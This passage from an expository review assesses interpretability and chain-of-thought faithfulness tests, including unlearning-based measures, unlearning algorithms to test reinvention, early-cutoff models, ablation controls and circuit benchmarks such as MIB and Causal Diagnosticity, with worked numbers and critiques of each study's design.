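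General damage is much smaller at the strengths used for the main results. Unlearning a step at those strengths changed the answer to its own question 8% to 32% of the time, and the answers to other questions 0.5% to 5.2% of the time. But a chain of thought on StrategyQA has 8.5 steps on average, and unlearning each one is another chance for the answer to change. For LLaMA-8B, unlearning a step changed 4.3% of the answers to other questions. If each step independently had that chance of changing the answer to its own question, 1 − 0.957^8.5, or 31%, of the chains would get a hard score of 1, the same as the reported figure. For LLaMA-3B, the same estimate gives 23%, far below the reported 71%.

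The estimate is rough, and it doesn't mean LLaMA-8B's result is all noise. Single steps changed its answer 14% of the time, well above 4.3%, so the changes must be concentrated in certain questions. Those may be the questions with faithful reasoning, or the ones on which the model was nearly undecided and any disturbance could change its answer.

Unlearning can also cause damage limited to the question's topic, because the unlearned step shares its subject and vocabulary with the question. Some steps state the answer. In one of the study's examples, unlearning such a step made the answer less likely, which could happen regardless of how the model had reached it.

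A matched control could separate faithful reasoning from local damage. The model would unlearn, to the same efficacy, a sentence of similar length on the same subject that has no bearing on the answer. If this changed the answer as often as unlearning the real steps did, FUR would be measuring damage. Tutek and colleagues didn't run this control. Their specificity check covers only other questions, so it can't detect damage confined to the question being tested.

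### Disagreement with other tests

Zaman and Srivastava applied FUR to chains of thought that, according to a judge model, did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. All of these chains are unfaithful by a test based on mentions. The researchers also tested the chains by replacing each one with three dots and counting it as faithful if the answer changed. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, the table shows how many chains were faithful by each test, out of those the test could be used on.

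| Model and questions | Three dots | FUR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, OpenbookQA | 16 of 54 | 32 of 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, StrategyQA | 12 of 68 | 47 of 56 |
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC-Easy | 531 of 1,181 | 239 of 711 |
| Gemma-3-4B, StrategyQA | 0 of 83 | 0 of 83 |

The judge often missed mentions of the hint, but the overall pattern held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words. They conclude that no single metric fully captures faithfulness.

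Much of the disagreement comes from how the tests select their cases. FUR tests only chains of thought where the model gives the same answer with and without the chain, while a chain counts as faithful under the three-dots test only if removing it changes the answer. A chain that FUR can test will therefore nearly always fail the three-dots test. For Llama on StrategyQA, the 12 chains that passed the three-dots test and the 56 that FUR could test add up to 68, the total. The resulting 18% and 84% don't contradict each other because they mostly describe different chains.

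FUR therefore also leaves out every chain of thought that the model needed to reach its answer, and those are the chains a reader would most want to check.

The hints may also have raised FUR's scores. They had just moved the model away from the answer it would otherwise have given, so a small disturbance might move it back. With hints, FUR changed 94% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers on OpenbookQA, compared with 69% in the original study without hints, though the 94% comes from only 34 cases.

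### Unlearning a discovery

When a model proves a known theorem, it may be recalling a proof from its training data. Yang's position paper *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making the model unlearn the theorem, then checking whether the model can derive it again. The paper reports no experiments.

Yang wants to remove the theorem's whole forget-closure, because a model that had unlearned only the theorem could reconstruct it from closely related facts. The forget-closure contains the theorem's statements and proofs, paraphrases of them, the intermediate results that lead to it, and longer chains of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct it. After checking for leftover knowledge, the tester gives the model a set of permitted axioms and tools and asks for the result. The tester then uses an external checker to see whether the model has succeeded. For a theorem, this could be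 Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and for an algorithm, a hidden set of test cases.

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a short string in a long text. Suppose we are looking for "ababc" and have matched "abab", but the next letter is wrong. A simple search goes back and starts again one letter further along. In KMP, the last two matched letters, "ab", are also the first two letters of "ababc", so the algorithm keeps them as the start of the next possible match and continues without going back in the text. It works out these overlaps in advance and stores them in a table called the prefix function.

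Yang suggests that the model might rederive KMP by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is the main idea of the algorithm, so it belongs in the forget-closure, and a prompt that mentioned it would give away much of the answer.

It is hard to say in general how much a forget-closure should include. A model could reconstruct the theorem from the axioms of mathematics or from any possible derivation, but removing all of that would leave nothing to derive the theorem from. The tester has to choose where to stop, and that choice largely determines how difficult the test is.

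Success and failure are both ambiguous in these tests. A model that succeeds may have derived the result or may have kept some of it, since checks for leftover knowledge can find some but can't prove that none remains. A model that fails may be unable to make discoveries, or the unlearning may have damaged abilities that the derivation needs. Unlearning the KMP string-matching algorithm, for example, could make a model worse at reasoning about repeated patterns in strings. Yang would check for damage with unrelated questions, but these could easily miss such a narrow loss.

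Yang expects the test to become stricter as unlearning improves. That will happen only if the methods also become more precise, because removing more related knowledge lowers the risk of leaks but raises the risk of damage.

### Reinventing algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the proposal to 20 well-known algorithms, using three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They rewarded each model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the target algorithm. They then gave the model a programming problem with a time limit that required an efficient algorithm of that kind. The model could run code, submit solutions and get feedback on failed attempts from a copy of itself. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint, and a step-by-step description.

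For 9 of the 20 algorithms, including KMP, no model ever recovered the algorithm without hints. The table gives some results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, in percent. "Forgotten" is the share of test questions about an algorithm on which the model showed no knowledge of it.

| Algorithm | Forgotten | Solved, no hint | Solved, general hint | Solved, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (run of numbers with the largest sum) | 100.0 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
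| Dijkstra (shortest path) | 72.1 | 55.5 | 70.3 | 85.9 |
| KMP (string search) | 95.0 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 56.2 |
| Moore vote (majority item in a list) | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Hierholzer (route using every connection once) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

In these experiments, unlearning may have removed too little in some cases and too much in others. Of the 20 algorithms, all three models forgot Dijkstra's the least, so leftover knowledge probably helped them recover it. After unlearning, Qwen rarely solved the Hierholzer problem even with every step spelled out, although it had solved almost all of the 20 problems before. Its failure without hints is therefore weak evidence about whether it could invent the algorithm. The Moore vote result is clearer because the model could write the program once it knew the steps. But following a description is easier than coming up with the idea, and unlearning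 may have damaged the ability to invent without affecting the ability to follow steps.

Unlearning sometimes damaged more than the targeted algorithm. Gemma-4-12B's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after it unlearned an algorithm that reverses a text-compression step. The model never recovered that algorithm without a step-by-step hint.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues blocked models from writing the algorithm's name without changing their weights. The average success rate across four models fell by 23 percentage points. The researchers interpret this as overreliance on memorized knowledge. It also shows that success can drop this far while all the knowledge is still in the weights.

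Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent such algorithms, because leftover knowledge would raise it. But damage from unlearning would lower the rate, and so would a habit of withholding the algorithm, which the training rewarded. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit that habit by keeping programming problems out of the unlearning data. Because the errors can go in either direction, the rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They also note that the results may not carry over to larger models.

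### Models with an early cutoff

An alternative to making a model unlearn a discovery is to train one only on text from before the discovery. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford present a 13-billion-weight model trained on English text from before 1931. One of their aims is to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

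So far they have tried a more modest test, in which they gave models trained on the old text a few examples of modern code and asked for new programs. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

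A model can still fail such a test for reasons other than a lack of inventiveness. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation, and talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap on knowledge tests. Part of the rest may come from scanning errors in the old books and newspapers. In a controlled comparison, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones. The modern twin doesn't control for these errors. A model trained on modern text with the same kinds of errors added would be a better control.

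Later facts can still leak into the training data through a modern introduction in an old book or a wrong date in a catalog. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, another such project's standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, so its developers trained a stricter version for physics.

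Testers can check a model for leaks by asking it about events after its training cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and counts correct answers about events after the cutoff as leakage. It also measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model. Descriptions of events after the cutoff should be more improbable.

A rise in surprise doesn't prove a clean cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, measured surprise year by year in histories compiled after that date. Later years were more surprising to the model, but also to other models trained on old texts, including one trained on one of the histories used in the test. Passing either test also wouldn't rule out a leak about the specific discovery the tester cares about.

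The surest way to rule out recall is to ask a model for a result that nobody had when its training ended. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. They also note that, while they were working, frontier models contributed to a previously unknown counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra.

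Such a success answers Yang's question of whether models can produce new knowledge, but doesn't identify what in the training data made the discovery possible. To study that, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on datasets with different proportions of facts that appear only once. Models trained on a higher proportion of these facts consistently made more discoveries, and differences in data diversity didn't explain the effect. Like ROAR, the experiment compares separately trained models, so it shows what kind of data helps models make discoveries but not which facts a particular model used.

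## Controls and trials on models whose workings are known

Removing something can change a model's behavior because the removed part did a particular job or because the removal caused general damage. Several of the earlier tests included controls to distinguish these causes. Hooker and colleagues removed random pixels, Elazar and colleagues removed random directions, and Tutek and colleagues checked the answers to unrelated questions.

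Such controls can show that a part matters more than similar parts, but not that the test finds the right parts. To check that, the tester has to run the test on a model whose workings are already known.

### Ablating the wrong thing

The first check is whether the ablation removes the intended part. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in existing code for ablating attention heads. Each head in a layer computes a list of numbers, and the output projection then mixes these lists into a single list, which the layer adds to the running total. The code zeroed a slice of the mixed list, where no slice belongs to a single head.

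Suppose a layer has two heads that output 2 and 3, and the projection turns them into their sum and their difference, (5, −1). To ablate the first head, we set its 2 to zero before the projection and get (3, −3). The faulty code would zero the first number after the projection, which removes part of what each head contributed and gives (0, −1).

Huang ablated each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small both ways. The model had to complete a repeated sequence of four words, such as "river apple chair stone. river apple chair", where the right answer is "stone". The effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty code still produces a ranking, so the mistake is not visible in the results. Huang's own code first checks automatically that only the chosen head's numbers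 change.

### When accuracy can't show an effect

GPT-2 Small completed 99.5% of the word sequences correctly but got none of a set of simple additions right. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, which is a floor effect. Near 100% there is a ceiling effect, because an ablation can greatly lower the probability of the right word and still leave it the most likely one. For example, if the right word is "stone" and its probability falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy doesn't change.

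Huang therefore used log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, measured in nats. The fall from 90% to 60% is a loss of ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41 nats. The additions had an average log-probability of −7.44, equivalent to a probability of about 0.06%, so the log-probability could still fall.

### Held-out data and matched heads

If a tester measures 144 heads and reports the five largest effects, those effects are partly luck, because some heads would rank highest even if none of them mattered. Huang chose the top five heads on 100 sequences and measured their effects on another 100. On the second set, ablating one of these heads worsened the model's predictions by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. The same-layer comparison matters because four of the five chosen heads were in the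 first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

The heads clearly affect this task, but they may affect other tasks too. Ablating them also made the model about 0.27 nats worse on the additions, so their effect on the word sequences was only 0.139 nats larger. About 8% of random sets of five heads had a difference at least that large (*p* = 0.078). In a rerun with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and *p* rose to 0.274. DistilGPT2's top heads passed this test (*p* = 0.001).

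The addition problems are a weak comparison because GPT-2 Small can't add. A change in the probability of an answer it would never give may only reflect a change in how readily it writes numbers. A better comparison would be a task that the model can do, but in a different way.

Huang puts causal claims on a ladder, and each rung needs more evidence than the one before:

1. Correlation: the part's activity varies with the behavior.
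2. Decodability: a probe can read the relevant information from the part.
3. Intervention effect: changing the part changes the behavior.
4. Specific causal contribution: the change affects this behavior more than others.
5. Mechanistic role: the tester knows what the part computes.

The phrase boundaries in BERT's final states reach the second rung. The five heads in GPT-2 Small reach the third but not the fourth. Three of them are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which depend on the output of an earlier layer. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the effect may come from putting the network in an off-distribution state.

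### Noise of the same size

In November, Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, introduced a stricter control. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence. Replacing a block's output with its average amounts to adding some list of numbers to that output. For the control, Kousar and Zia shuffled the list before adding it. If the ablation adds (3, 0, −4), the control might add (−4, 3, 0), which has the same size and enters at the same place but no longer matches what the block computed. They then calculated:

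content effect = accuracy with the control − accuracy with the ablation

A positive value means that the ablation did more harm than noise of the same size. They tested this on 50,000 photos. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one block cost 0.34 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. The controls overturned several findings:

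| Finding | After a better control |
|---|---|
| One attention block matters most, because ablating it costs 1.13 points | Shuffled noise costs 1.29 points there, and noise with randomly flipped signs costs 1.35 |
| Three blocks in the largest model have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points, based on one shuffle | Averaged over ten shuffles, the effects are 0.00 to 0.09 points |
| In the four strongest pairs of blocks, a joint ablation adds extra damage that separately shuffled noise doesn't | When both blocks get the same shuffle, only one pair still clearly does |

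The last row shows that a control can be badly matched. Two neighboring blocks often push the network's state in similar directions, and shuffling them separately destroys this alignment.

The method can detect content effects where they exist. In two classifiers that use only attention, ablating a block was worse than noise by up to 4.2 points (DeiT-Small) and 1.0 point (Swin-T). But ablations also did more damage overall in these networks. Content effects were about 20% of the damage in the smallest MambaVision model, 24% in Swin-T and 91% in DeiT-Small.

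Kousar and Zia conclude that the damage from ablating one MambaVision block mostly reflects its position. A safer conclusion is that we can't infer what the block contributed from the size of the damage. The control leaves the block's output in place and adds noise to it, while the ablation removes information, so the two could do equal damage for different reasons. The noise can also be unusually harsh. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the ablation.

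Ablating whole groups gave a clearer result. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest model lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects, while aligned noise in the same blocks lowered it by 7.8. Evidently, the network can do without the information in some of these blocks only if others remain.

The study also found a drawback of log-probability. Nearly every block's ablation differed from noise when measured by log-probability, but the right class kept about the same rank among the 1,000 possible classes. The ablations had mostly changed the model's confidence, so a tester should report rank or accuracy as well.

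### Ablating another task's circuit

If some parts of a network matter for every task, ablating a circuit can do more damage than ablating random parts even when the circuit isn't specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore also ablated circuits from other tasks. They studied six tasks in five language models and identified the circuits with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each part without testing the parts one by one.

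For most tasks, zeroing the circuit did more harm than zeroing a random set with the same number of heads and blocks. But zeroing another task's circuit did almost as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits passed the random control largely because they shared parts that many tasks need. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits.

Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points. However, they varied greatly between examples. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in at least half of the examples, compared with 89% for heads and blocks.

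Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, turn this comparison into a score:

net = damage to the circuit's own task − average damage to the other tasks

A damage score of 1 means as much harm as replacing every head under study. On four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the circuits found by one version of EAP-IG damaged their own task about as much as removing the best circuits did. On three tasks their net score was negative, because removing them damaged the other tasks more than their own.

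### Data and networks with known answers

The simplest way to get a known answer is to generate artificial data. If the label is 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and a third feature has no effect on it, an attribution method should give the third feature a score of zero, provided the model follows the formula. A model may compute the label some other way, as Hooker and colleagues showed with artificial data. If the features vary independently, a model that is almost always right must respond to them roughly as the formula does, but if they are correlated, it may not.

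A more direct way is to build the network, like the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues tested. The compiler Tracr, for example, turns a short program into a transformer's weights. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so InterpBench trains new networks to work like the compiled ones, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains. The training swaps values between inputs and rewards the new network for responding as the compiled circuit would. It also penalizes any influence from parts outside the circuit. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of ordinary networks.

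### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* uses one such network, trained to do the name task with a known circuit. It measures how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, while replacing each connection in turn and measuring the exact effect scored only 0.28. A random ranking scored 0.44, so small differences mean little, but 0.28 is still surprisingly low for a method that doesn't rely on estimates. *MIB* suggests two reasons. The method is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

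Nobody knows the right circuits in the benchmark's four ordinary models, so for these it uses the faithfulness score from circuit tests, which is 1 when a circuit matches the full model. It computes the score for circuits of many sizes and summarizes the resulting curve with two numbers. CPR is the area under the curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so a lower CMD is better. If the smaller half of the circuits score 0.6 and the larger half score 1.4, CPR is 1.0, the same as if every circuit matched the model, but CMD is 0.4 because every circuit is off by 0.4.

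EAP-IG did best overall in the original results. In a 2025 competition, teams improved on it by averaging several methods or by dropping connections whose effect changed sign between examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner, since the best method depended on the measure. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1, using a gradient-based method called RelP.

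The newest results, from October, are for Vaidyanathan and colleagues' JuntaLearner, which removes parts in sets, from large to small. Its CMD averaged about 0.24 over 12 model-task combinations, compared with 0.92 for MAttr, another recent method. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance.

A second part of the benchmark tests methods that look for a concept in a network's state, such as the continent a city is on. For continents in Llama 3.1, swaps based on distributed alignment search changed the answer as expected 75% of the time, and a more flexible version from the competition did so 83% of the time. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find a concept that isn't in the model, and that it would score well for doing so on a benchmark that measures only success.

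### Causal Diagnosticity

To test metrics for written explanations, the tester needs explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, get them by editing facts in a model, a procedure they call Causal Diagnosticity:

1. Make two edited versions of a model, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer.
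2. Ask whether Rihanna is a singer. Both versions should say no, but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to fit each version. Each explanation is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other.
4. Have a metric score both explanations for the same version, and check whether it prefers the faithful one.

diagnosticity = share of pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher + ½ × share of ties

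A metric that gives random scores gets 50%. Besides these factual questions, the tasks are analogies, counting, and multi-step questions. In the analogies, one version can use the fact that Paris is a capital, while the other can use only the fact that it is in France. In the counting task, the edits change which objects are fruits but not the number of fruits. One multi-step question is whether one actor has more children than another, and the edit changes one number without changing the answer.

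Four of the metrics come from Lanham and colleagues: cutting the explanation short, replacing it with dots, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words influence the answer and the explanation, and can score explanations written before or after the answer. The table gives diagnosticity in percent, first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

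| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with dots | 82.8 / 89.3 | 56.1 / 81.0 | 63.0 / 84.3 | 68.2 / 58.5 |
| Cut short | 75.6 / 83.8 | 53.4 / 85.9 | 56.6 / 72.4 | 46.8 / 43.5 |
| Insert mistakes | 53.4 / 42.7 | 59.0 / 63.9 | 61.4 / 57.9 | 54.2 / 40.2 |
| Paraphrase | 55.6 / 52.5 | 53.5 / 43.0 | 42.5 / 38.5 | 44.8 / 52.5 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 55.9 / 59.8 | 31.8 / 93.9 | 53.9 / 50.6 | 44.2 / 48.8 |
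| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 55.4 / 54.0 | 34.5 / 89.8 | 55.1 / 46.6 | 43.8 / 65.8 |
| Simulatability | 50.1 / 50.7 | 50.1 / 50.1 | 49.9 / 50.0 | 50.2 / 51.2 |

The metric that replaces the explanation with dots was the only one that reliably beat chance on every task with both models. The analogy results are best ignored because the edits often failed on that task. In more than half of the pairs, the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly unfaithful explanation than to the faithful one.

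Metrics that measure the change in the answer's probability did much better than those that only register whether the answer changed. With Qwen on the factual questions, the dots test scored 82.8% using probability and 50.0% using answer changes. The answer rarely changed, so the two explanations nearly always tied on the second metric. Huang found the same problem with accuracy.

The results also depend on how the benchmark scores the metrics. In an earlier version of the study, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat chance. That version counted ties as failures, and the dots test scored 28.0% for Gemma on the factual questions, compared with 89.3% later. Half credit for ties could have raised 28% to at most 64%, so something else in the scoring must have changed. In the final version, they note that scores depend heavily on whether a metric treats a rise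 in the answer's probability like a fall.

In the main experiments, the edit is a statement in the prompt, and the model's weights don't change. The faithful explanation therefore agrees with the prompt and the unfaithful one contradicts it, so a metric could score well by detecting agreement, even if the model never used the fact. Editing the weights instead gave similar results for analogies and counting, but the weight edits succeeded much less often on the factual questions.

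### From planted mechanisms to ordinary models

Ordinary models are probably more redundant than the ones in these trials. InterpBench's training penalizes influence from outside the circuit, which discourages the kind of backup that makes removal tests hard to interpret. In GPT-2 Small on the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, so an ordinary removal test ranks the backups first. When they averaged over runs that held various later parts at their original values, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. This problem would not appear in a network with no backups. Holding later parts fixed is not a general solution, since holding all of them fixed made JuntaLearner's circuits worse in GPT-2 and Llama.

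Exact testing of single connections also had conflicting results in the two halves of *MIB*. It did worse than random on the planted circuit, but its CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2's name task was among the best. The two scores measure different things, because a set of connections can reproduce a model's behavior without being the set the model normally relies on. Researchers can check for this only in the planted network, where the circuit is known.

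If a test misses the only route to an answer in a planted network, it will probably also fail on networks with several routes, unless the planted network's unusual training caused the failure. Success on a planted network is weaker evidence of how the test will perform on other networks. A harder trial would plant two routes to the same answer, along with a part that becomes active only when another fails, and check whether the test can tell these apart.

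Causal Diagnosticity has a similar gap. Each edited model is supposed to have one reason for its answer, and the metric only has to score that reason higher than a false one. An ordinary answer may depend on several facts, and an explanation that names only one of them is sound but incomplete. A metric could score 100% on all four tasks and still fail to detect such omissions.
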